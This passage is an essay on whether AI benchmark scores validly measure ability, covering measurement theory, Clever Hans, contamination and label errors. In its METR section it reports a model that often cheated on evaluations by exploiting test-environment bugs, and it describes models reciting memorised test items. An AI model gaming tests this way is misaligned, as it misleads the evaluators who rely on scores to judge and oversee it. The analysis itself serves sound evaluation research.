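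Kearns then tested whether the capabilities predict anything new. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to work out how its scores depend on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%.

| Method of prediction | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| An earlier method that assumes no measurement error | 1.473 |
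| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |

The new model did better than the earlier method on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference between their averages was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from a single task, on reasoning about sequences of events.

The sample is also less impressive than its size suggests. The earlier researchers who found the general factor cut the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 because many were redundant. Kearns dropped only the 181 with missing results. All the questions were multiple choice and came from one collection. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis is exploratory and can't show that a capability causes a score.

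Kearns argues for using many benchmarks on the grounds that their separate faults should average out. That works for faults that raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others, but wrong answer keys mostly lower them. If one task had a wrong key for 5% of its questions and every model lost the same number of points, the correlations between that task and the others would not change. Kearns used only each model's average score on a task, so the analysis could not identify a single question with a wrong key.

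## When does a correct answer fail to show the ability?

A wrong answer key mostly takes points away from models that deserve them. A test can also give a point to a model that reached the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Checking the answers won't reveal this fault, because the whole key may be correct and every answer may match it. To explain the fault, we need to know how an ability has to be connected to a score.

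Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A thermometer is valid for temperature because heating it makes the mercury rise. An intelligence test is valid if intelligence exists and differences in it cause differences in scores.

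Borsboom had worked out this account in his dissertation, where he argues that measurement can't be defined by correlation. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8 among people, but bathroom scales don't measure height. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning correlate almost perfectly, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a microphone doesn't measure light. A metre stick still measures length when all the rods in a batch are the same length, even though the readings then can't correlate with anything.

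On this account, a test is either valid for an attribute or it isn't, and how precisely it measures the attribute is a separate question. Borsboom claims that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, but he declines to say that John's intelligence causes John's score.

### Networks and interpretations

This deliberately broke with how psychologists had thought about validity for half a century. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, had introduced "construct validity" for tests of attributes that are not "operationally defined". In one of their examples, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is a fact about two measurements, but if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, others can object that it might measure academic ambition.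 X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and hardly at all with the students' social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a psychological concept gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other concepts and to things people can observe. A test is valid for the concept to the extent that its results fit the network. Psychologists can therefore come to trust a test over the standard by which they first judged it. They originally valued Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgement. Cronbach and Meehl compared this to how the thermometer displaced the sense of touch, much as Chang did later.

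Borsboom objects that psychology's networks are too loose to single out one attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, years of schooling might qualify. Cronbach and Meehl also want researchers to rule out rival explanations of the scores, and Borsboom says these are rivals to the hypothesis that a real attribute produces the scores. In that case, the test is valid if that hypothesis is true, and fitting the network is only evidence for it. This seems right about the anxiety test, though Cronbach and Meehl could still say that researchers can check only the network.

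Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted the idea of validity from the test itself to the conclusions people draw from it. In 1989 Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and decisions that people base on test scores. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds that more ambitious claims need more support. For example, the claim that a company can hand its routine software repairs to a model needs much more support than the claim that the model passed 65% of the items on a coding benchmark. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* explains Kane's method, in which one first states the intended interpretation and use of a score, including every inference from the score to the decision, and then evaluates the evidence for each inference.

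Borsboom answers with a joke test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" is well supported and therefore valid, but the test is plainly not valid. He concludes that calling an interpretation valid means only that it is true.

Kane's method is probably more useful for a buyer, who has to make a decision and can list the steps leading to it. But one of those steps will usually be the assumption that a higher score reflects more of some ability, and Borsboom explains what would make that assumption false.

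### The ability as a cause

Even when an ability affects a score, other causes can distort the score. In another of Borsboom's examples, someone compares the genetic quality of seeds by the height of the grass they produce, and a gardener then mows half the lawn. The height still depends on the seeds, so the test is valid for seed quality, but it has also become a valid test for lawn mowers. To learn about the seeds alone, one has to mow all of the grass or none of it.

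A coding benchmark can be a valid measure of coding ability and also of anything else that raises scores, such as having seen the items before. A strict operationalist cannot make this distinction, because she defines coding ability as the benchmark score.

However, the 2004 definition doesn't tell us whether a particular correct answer shows the ability, and adding that the ability must have caused the answer wouldn't be enough. Suppose a pupil is so good at algebra that her teacher, sure she will finish early, sends her to fetch some papers during the exam. She finds the answer key on the desk, copies it and gets full marks. Her skill caused the marks, since a weaker pupil would have stayed in her seat, but she solved nothing. If the teacher always sends the best pupil, differences in skill cause differences in marks, so the exam is valid under the definition as written.

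The philosopher Donald Davidson met this difficulty in 1973, when he was trying to say what makes an action intentional. It isn't enough that the person's wants and beliefs give a reason for the action and cause it. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows he could do this by loosening his hold, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His want and his belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. Brewer says that the letting go does not depend on the climber's reasons "in the right way".

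Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain. By analogy, a deviant route is a way of reaching the correct answer without using the ability being tested, as when the pupil copies the key. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson recalls that he had once been optimistic about stating sufficient conditions for intentional action in causal terms. He came to think that the power to act freely is a causal power, but that nobody can define it without using the notion of intention. Testers may be in the same position. They can say that the pupil's marks should come from her working out the answers, but "working out the answers" already describes someone using algebra.

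This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define ability from scratch, but less serious for Borsboom and his colleagues, who assume the attribute exists before anyone tests it. They also say that researchers should study the processes by which an attribute affects the score, and doing so would soon reveal the key on the desk. Their advice is better than their definition here, because any such process satisfies the definition.

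### Clever Hans

Around 1904 a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, was showing the public a horse called Hans that tapped a hoof to give correct answers to questions about addition, fractions and the date. A commission that included a circus manager, several teachers and the director of the zoo found no trickery. Hans answered other people's questions even when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a secret signal.

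The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. He held up cards with numbers on them, sometimes without looking at them first. Hans was right about nine times in ten or better when the questioner knew the number, and fewer than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans heard both. Hans failed to give the sum. He also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner.

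Pfungst worked out the cause by watching the people. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head rose slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten had been giving these signals for years without knowing it. Pfungst found that he could start and stop the tapping by bending and straightening, without asking anything. He then took the horse's part and could tap out numbers that other people were only thinking of.

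The questioner did the arithmetic that produced Hans's correct answers. On the causal account, the demonstrations were a valid test of how well Hans could see small movements, but they couldn't measure his skill at arithmetic because he had none.

Anyone who looked only at Hans's successes would have been misled, because he did well at addition, fractions and dates, as a horse that could calculate would. The number of taps also changed when the sum changed, so Hans passed the test that an outcome should follow the reasons closely. That test seems at first to capture what was missing in Davidson's climber. To expose the deviant route, Pfungst had to guess that the questioner might matter and change what the questioner knew while keeping the sum the same.

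A strict operationalist who defines arithmetic as tapping the right number when asked a question must say that Hans could do arithmetic, and that the people who admired him for it were not mistaken.

A system can pass some AI test tasks by doing nothing. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an examination of ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. On one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, presumably because the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking as it was. Suppose that a real agent passes 50%, including all of the tasks that the idle one passes. Of every 62 tasks that the idle agent fails, the real agent passes only 12, or 19%. It may deserve credit for its other passes too, since an agent that understands the airline's rules should refuse a forbidden change. But the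 outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent refused for that reason or never started the task.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, could not decide how to score OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is the time people would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

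METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, so it calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
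|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart partly because of how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a hypothetical model might pass 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it might solve 40% without cheating, cheat on 20% and fail the rest. If we fit a standard S-shaped curve to the success rates at those two lengths, with length on a logarithmic scale, the horizon is 8.5 hours when cheating counts as failure. It is 16 hours when we leave out the runs with cheating, because the model then passes half of the remaining long runs. When cheating counts as success, the horizon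 is about 50 hours, which is about six times the lowest estimate and three times as long as any task in the set.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving out runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours was far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not think GPT-5.6 Sol would allow fully automated AI research or that it reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

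Each way of scoring the runs assumes something about what the model would have done if the deviant route had been closed. Counting them as failures assumes it would have failed all of those tasks. It may well have been able to solve some, as the algebra pupil could have solved her equations, so a correct answer by a deviant route doesn't show that the ability is missing either. Leaving the runs out assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, which is too generous if models cheat more when a task is too hard for them. Counting them as successes credits the model with honest solutions it never produced. METR could close the routes it has found and run the tasks again, but undetected cheating still counts as success in all three calculations.

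Asking which of the three horizons is right assumes that the model had some ability at long tasks that the figures could measure wrongly. If METR's standard method defined the horizon, the horizon would be 11.3 hours, with some uncertainty because the number of tasks is limited, and that would settle the question. A strict operationalist could reply that three procedures define three horizons, and that METR was only looking for the one that best predicts other things. That would explain why METR consulted other benchmarks, but it fits less well with METR's description of all three figures as poor measurements of the same model's capabilities.

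### Who decides which routes are deviant?

METR's definition refers to what a task forbids and to the constraints that evaluators expect, so somebody has to decide what those are. A ten-year-old who uses a calculator in an arithmetic test has taken a deviant route, but an engineer who uses one to check the load on a beam has not, and it would be strange to test engineers without calculators. Programmers routinely look things up on the web, so a benchmark that forbids web searches may measure the wrong thing for an employer who wants to know how a model will do at work. If she wants to know what the model can do on a problem that nobody has solved, however, its score on a benchmark that allows searches may reflect other people's solutions.

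Testers do choose which routes to allow, and an operationalist could say they need only write that choice into the procedure and define the ability by the result. This works well enough for calculators. But METR's rule against exploiting bugs also covers bugs that nobody has noticed yet, which no list of forbidden routes could include. When an evaluator comes across a new one, she can judge without a list whether the model solved the task. To do that, like the surveyor who added temperature to her precautions, she needs some idea of what the procedure is for.

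Many of the routes that people call deviant work only when someone already has the answer or has set up a test. Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer, the pupil needed a key that somebody else had written, and a model that exploits a bug in a test environment needs that environment. Such routes are useless when people most want the ability, which is when they have a problem and nobody has the answer yet. A calculator works even if nobody has done the sum before. A web search is in between, because it helps with questions that someone has already answered, which is enough for a lawyer looking up a statute.

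Some cases remain unsettled. A programmer who notices that a simple change meets every stated requirement, and skips the elaborate work her client had in mind, may be doing excellent engineering or cutting a corner. Two careful evaluators could disagree about a model that did the same, even if they knew everything it had done. The score for such a run depends partly on a ruling, as the operationalist rightly says. But the operationalist is wrong about the pupil with the answer key, because every evaluator who knew what had happened would say that the pupil hadn't done the algebra.

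### Does the ability have to work as it does in people?

A calculator multiplies by methods that no child uses, but its answers aren't deviant, and the causal account doesn't imply that they are. The account requires that the ability exist and affect the score, whatever it is made of. An unfamiliar kind of test taker does change how much one can infer from a correct answer. Someone who solves a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add fractions, and examiners rely on such regularities without thinking about them, but they don't know in advance which ones hold for a language model.

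In *Position*, which dates from 2025, Jo and Wilson (2026) propose that evaluators state their theory of capability, meaning what they take an ability to be and how it produces answers. They argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed such a theory. When a program has one job, such as detecting a rare disease, people know what being good at it means and can choose a suitable measure. But a single question on a general benchmark may draw on remembered facts, language and several kinds of reasoning, and it is unclear which of them a higher score reflects.

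Most evaluations follow classical test theory and treat the average number of correct answers as the ability. Models that treat ability as a latent variable may rank two systems with equal averages differently. Cognitive diagnostic models assume a set of separate skills that a test taker either has or lacks, such as the addition and subtraction needed to work out 3 + 4 − 1. Each question also has a "slip" probability, the chance that someone with the skills gets it wrong, and a "guess" probability, the chance that someone without them gets it right by luck or by a shortcut.

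The guess probability puts a number on deviant routes. Suppose that half of the models taking a test have the skills for a certain question, and that they slip 10% of the time. If models without the skills get it right 20% of the time, the probability that a model which answered correctly has the skills is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having the ability, and would answer a question correctly 90% of the time with the ability and 60% of the time without it, by using a shortcut. A correct answer then raises the probability that it has the ability from 50% to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Three correct answers would raise it to 77% if the guesses on different questions were independent. But a shortcut that works on one question in a benchmark often works on many others, in which case the extra answers add very little evidence.

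With these models, evaluators must also decide whether to allow a second way of solving a problem. One version assumes that a question requires every skill on its list, while another assumes that any one of the skills is enough, which suits problems with several good solutions. An evaluator who uses the first version for a question that the tested models can solve without some of the listed skills will treat a real ability as a lucky guess.

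Jo and Wilson don't think the theories can be applied unchanged from people to language models. All the theories treat errors as random, but language models' errors are often systematic. A model may do worse because of a question's wording or format, the evaluator's choice of settings, or what came earlier in the conversation. Jo and Wilson would add a term for each of these influences. Psychologists can learn something about a person's effort from response time, but a model's response time depends largely on its hardware, so they suggest measuring how much computation a model uses when it can vary the amount. They think no theory is strictly better than the others, and they offer a card on which evaluators can record and justify their assumptions.

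Such a card would have shown readers which assumption went with each of the three time horizons. But an evaluator can't use it to decide which theory to pick, and a company could pick the one that makes its model look best. If no evidence could count for or against a theory of capability, choosing one would be another way of defining the ability by decision.

Evaluators can test these theories because they make different predictions. If a model has the skills a question needs, it should usually still answer correctly when someone changes the numbers or removes a suspected shortcut. If it relied on the shortcut, its score should fall towards chance, as Hans's did when the questioner hadn't seen the card.

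## Does training on the test make the score wrong?

The most common shortcut is to have seen the test's questions before. Suppose a pupil scores 20 out of 40 on a maths exam in March and 30 on the same exam in June. She may have learned fractions in between, or she may have practised on multiple-choice papers until she could spot the obviously wrong options and finish in time, or a friend may have told her ten of the answers.

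These explanations differ in how far the improvement carries over to other tasks. If she learned fractions, she will do better on any exam that includes them, and when halving a recipe. If she practised the format, she will do better on other multiple-choice papers, but perhaps not when she has to show her working. If her friend told her the answers, she will do better on this exam and on nothing else.

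If mathematical ability is just the mark on this exam, it rose by ten marks in each case. A strict operationalist can call the friend's help unfair and predict that it won't help her elsewhere, but he can't say that a mark of 30 overstates her ability.

Some people have defended themselves in this way. Around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each child's gain on a test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Most people thought this was a scandal. They may have objected partly to the secrecy, but even if the contractors had been open about their method from the start, parents would still have wanted to know whether their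 children had learned anything.

### An old test and a new one

Researchers who study testing call the general problem Campbell's law, after the American psychologist Donald Campbell. He argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it is meant to monitor. For example, a police department can raise the share of crimes it appears to solve by waiting to record a complaint until it has solved the case.

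To find out how much this affects school tests, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991) studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States that published every school's results. In 1986 the district switched from one commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, to a similar one, Test B. Both tests report scores in school years and months, so a score of 3.7 was average for third-graders at the time of year when the district tested them.

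In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 of the schools. The table shows the maths score of the median school.

| Year | Test | Median school in maths |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, given by the district | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, given by the district | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, given by the district | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

The schools scored about four months lower on the old test than they had in 1986, although the district's own figures seemed to show that scores had fallen when the new test was introduced and then recovered. The four-month drop understates the difference between the two tests, because the publisher had set the old test's averages seven years earlier. With newer averages, the median school's score on the old test was about six months below its score on Test B.

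The children might not have tried hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the real one. The scores were within one month of the real ones. This also suggests that the teachers hadn't drilled the exact questions. If they had, the children should have done worse on the parallel form, unless the extra practice happened to make up for it. So the gains were probably more like those of the pupil who practised on multiple-choice papers than those of the pupil with the helpful friend.

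A different test might also be harder. For one comparison, the researchers wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions, which they expected children to find harder. To adjust for this, they used pupils in two other districts, where Test B was not high-stakes, to work out which scores on the two tests correspond. After this adjustment, children in the first district still scored 15 percentile points lower in maths on the new test than on Test B.

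The evidence was weaker in reading, where the median school did as well on Test C as on Test B in 1990. The results were also preliminary and came from one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which attacks the idea that high stakes inflate scores, complains that neither the district nor the tests are identified. The complaint is fair, since nobody can go back to the same schools and check. Koretz and colleagues had promised secrecy because districts feared the political risk, but one of their main sites still dropped out weeks before the testing.

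Koretz and colleagues doubted that many citizens care about "mathematics as tested by Test B but not Test C". A strict operationalist, however, recognizes only mathematics as measured by a particular test. An operationalist of this kind would report that Test B mathematics went up while Test C mathematics went down, and would have no reason to call the published scores misleading.

### Rebuilding an arithmetic benchmark

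Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because language models learn from text that comes largely from the web, and many benchmarks are on the web too. There is so much of this text that the company training the model can't easily check it all.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made the same kind of comparison as Koretz, but with language models. In 2021, OpenAI had published GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Zhang and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. They matched the new problems to GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above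 the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly every version of several model families did worse. With sets of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three or four points. The best models of the time, from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on the old and new problems.

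Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Seeing the items also didn't always raise the score. The largest model from the French company Mistral had no gap, while its smaller ones did. Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for only one model, so Zhang and colleagues think the largest had probably learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems just as well as old ones.

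Some models had a gap but showed little sign of having seen the items. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest, and a model with one of the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may train on similar problems, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls heavy training on a type of task "biased overtraining" and treats it as separate from contamination.

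### Inflated, or just harder?

Programs may score lower on fresh items because those items are harder, so a gap alone doesn't show that the old scores were inflated. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark that tests whether programs can name the object in a picture. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. But the programs stayed in nearly the same order, and the better ones lost less, which we wouldn't expect if they had got ahead by fitting the old pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

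Separating the two explanations requires test takers who can't have seen the old items. If a model falls from 80 to 68 and these test takers fall from 75 to 71, difficulty accounts for about 4 of the model's 12 points. Koretz used the pupils in the other two districts for this comparison. Zhang and colleagues used people and two models trained only on data from before 2021. The models did about equally well on both sets, but they were so weak at arithmetic that they would probably have failed most problems of either kind, so the people are better evidence. Still, problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

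Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell what a gap means. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model tested on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 11 of the 30 (36.7%) from 2025, which appeared after its training ended. The paper attributes the drop to harder or less familiar problems, because the model settled on an answer less often but was always right when it did. But remembering an answer could also help a model settle on one, and 11 correct answers is a small number, so the result seems to fit either explanation.

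*VeRA* (2026), a study of 16 models, has a better design. It used competition problems rewritten so that each required the same computation on new inputs, and experts checked the results. Accuracy fell by 14 points on the 2024 AIME problems and by about half as much on the 2025 ones. If new inputs generally made problems harder, accuracy should have fallen about equally on both sets. Accuracy also held up on Beyond-AIME, a set whose problems are at least as hard but have not circulated as widely. Anyone who attributes the drops to difficulty therefore has to explain why rewriting made mainly the best-known problems harder.

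*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tries a more radical way to hold difficulty fixed. It keeps the words and numbers of GSM8K problems but changes what the arithmetic signs mean, so that the solutions are new. A statistical test for memorised text flagged between 21% and 78% of the original problems, depending on the model, and none of the altered ones. The paper concludes that difficulty can't explain the result. But a problem in which "+" no longer means addition is surely harder for anyone who learned ordinary arithmetic, so difficulty wasn't held fixed.

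The same doubt applies to a recent comparison. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two models scored lower after researchers made small changes to 89 coding tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the models have adapted to the particular tasks. That is plausible, but an extra requirement can make a task harder for everyone, and the paper includes no test takers who were new to both versions.

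### What the models remembered

If a model can reproduce a test item from memory, the item was in its training data, however hard the item is. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which works much like the programmer's benchmark and consists of 500 coding tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty hidden tests and contamination as the reasons.

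OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software it was repairing, had added such an option around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about each task, and used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and repair when given only the task's identification number.

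This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much it raised their scores. OpenAI says that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, but doesn't say how many points this adds. The `edit_only` case isn't clear-cut either, because a human expert on Django might remember the same release notes and would count that as knowing her job. Remembering them also got the model past a test that might have rejected a good repair, so contamination may have hidden another fault in the benchmark.

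*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has stronger evidence about base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. After answering one test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test and their answers, none of which were in its input. It reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". It recited 80% of the GSM8K test problems and 96% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, in this way, which the difficulty of the problems can't explain.

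Correcting the score is harder than finding the leak. The researchers propose marking every recited item wrong, which moves ERNIE from first to last among four models and cuts its GSM8K score from 91% to 17%. That is surely too low an estimate of its arithmetic, because it assumes the model would have failed every problem it recited. (METR's standard method makes the same assumption about runs with cheating.) The model recited about 80% of the problems, so the 17% comes from the other 20%, of which it solved about 86%. But 86% may be too high, since the model could have seen some of these problems without reciting them.

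The most direct way to measure the effect is to contaminate a model on purpose. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) did this by training small models on web text mixed with the test problems from MATH, another set of competition problems. A single copy of the test was enough to raise a model's score above the limit that the usual extrapolations predict for any amount of clean training. Further training on other MATH problems sometimes lowered the contaminated models' test scores, apparently because it overwrote the remembered answers. A strict operationalist would have to say that practice made the models whose scores fell worse at mathematics. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

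### Making "unseen" part of the procedure

The operationalist's best reply is that nobody should have counted these scores. On this view, the procedure requires that the test taker has not seen the items, just as measuring with a rod requires checking its temperature, so running a benchmark on a contaminated model is a mistake in execution. The operationalist would say that OpenAI was checking whether people had followed the procedure when it tested the three models for contamination, and that the Texarkana contractors had not carried out the test.

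This accounts for most of what people say about contamination without mentioning an ability behind the score. An inflated score is one that somebody got by breaking the rules, and the proper score is the one the same model would get on items it hadn't seen.

But the word "unseen" doesn't settle what counts as having seen an item, so somebody has to decide. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five ways in which information about an answer can reach a model, and argue that keeping the items private prevents only one of them. The case reports behind a private medical benchmark may be on the web. A question may ask the model to predict a discovery that scientists made before the model's training ended. New word problems may follow an old template so closely that the model doesn't need to reason. And a model may look up the answer during the test.

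*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, adds that models come to fit a popular benchmark even without a leak or bad faith, because over the years developers keep whichever techniques raise the score.

One could add a rule against each of these, but the rules have to stop somewhere, because a model that has seen nothing relevant can't solve anything. Arithmetic textbooks are full of problems like those in GSM8K, and nobody wants to forbid training on them. Angulo and colleagues count earlier access as contamination only if it lets the system reach the score "by a route other than the capability claimed". To apply that definition, one must already have an idea of the capability. Even with the definition, two outsiders who used the scheme to code published documents often disagreed, mostly about when a category applied.

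Two tests can have the same format but need opposite rules about seeing the questions in advance. Suppose a geography quiz asks for the capital of every country in the world. A pupil who has seen all the questions and learned the answers knows the capitals, and nobody would call her score inflated. If she learned the answers to 200 arithmetic problems in the same way, her score would tell us little about her arithmetic. Both tests consist of questions and a key, so the procedure doesn't explain why seeing the questions matters only in arithmetic. It matters there because people want to know whether she can solve problems that aren't on the test, whereas the geography quiz already covers every capital.

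The operationalist can accept this without talking about hidden abilities, by saying that he adds whichever condition makes the score predict best. In arithmetic, scores on unseen problems, unlike scores on memorised ones, predict how someone will do on the next problem. For capitals, the next question will be one of the old ones, so requiring unseen questions would be pointless. This is a good reason for the rule, and it doesn't assume a single attribute like *g*.

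However, it changes what he is defining. If the rule is meant to show how many new problems the test taker would solve, then he cares about that number, and a score on 200 items estimates it. The estimate can be wrong even if the test taker has seen none of the items, because the 200 items may be unusually easy or the answer key may contain mistakes. If the programmer's colleagues forbid contaminated runs because they want to know how the model will do on programs nobody has written yet, they should also care that it wrote ten working programs and got no credit for them.

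## Can an answer key be wrong, or is disagreement among annotators information?

The programmer could check her ten items by running the code. Someone can likewise check an arithmetic key by redoing the sum, or a virology key by looking up the evidence. A key that lists influenza as having a DNA genome is wrong, however many people helped to write it, because influenza's genome is RNA. But many benchmarks consist of questions such as whether a comment is offensive, or whether one sentence follows from another. Their builders usually have several people, called annotators, label each item, and take the most common label as the answer, known as the gold label.

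If "offensive" means only "the label that most of our annotators chose", the key can't be wrong. A similar definition is sometimes reasonable. If a website wants to hide whatever most of its users would find offensive, a vote is a good way to learn their opinions. But the annotators are only a sample of the users. Suppose 60% of users would call a certain comment offensive. If five randomly chosen users vote on it, the majority will say "not offensive" about 32% of the time, and the site will have the wrong label. The definition rules out error only if it refers to the votes of those five people, and their votes matter only as evidence of what users in general think.

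### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They couldn't check millions of items by hand, so they started with a method called confident learning. They trained a program on part of each collection and used it to estimate how probable each possible label was for items it hadn't been trained on. The method uses these estimates to work out roughly how often things of one kind carry the label of another, such as tigers labelled as cheetahs, and so how many labels are wrong. It flags that many items, starting with those where a different label's probability exceeded the existing label's by the most.

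Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest collections. Each worker said whether the item matched the answer key's label, the program's label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the key's label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers said it matched. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags, which implies that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the collections. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches.

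In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 labels failed this check, or about 6%. The workers agreed on a replacement for only 1,428 of them. In 597 cases a majority thought both labels fit, in 293 a majority thought neither did, and in 598, about a fifth of the supposed errors, no answer had a majority. Among film reviews labelled positive or negative, three-quarters of the supposed errors had no majority answer. Those labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so a label may match what the reviewer thought even if strangers can't tell from the text.

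Experts also looked at random ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged, taking over a minute for each instead of the workers' five seconds. They rejected 16% of the labels, so Northcutt and colleagues put the total error rate closer to 20%. But more than half of the rejected labels belonged to pictures with two right answers. If a photograph shows a desk with a computer on it, the label "desk" is true, and the fault lies in a scoring rule that gives no credit for "computer".

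Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on the whole test, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 items with an agreed replacement label. On those items, NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake its larger relative ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of relabelled items rose from about 3% to 9%.

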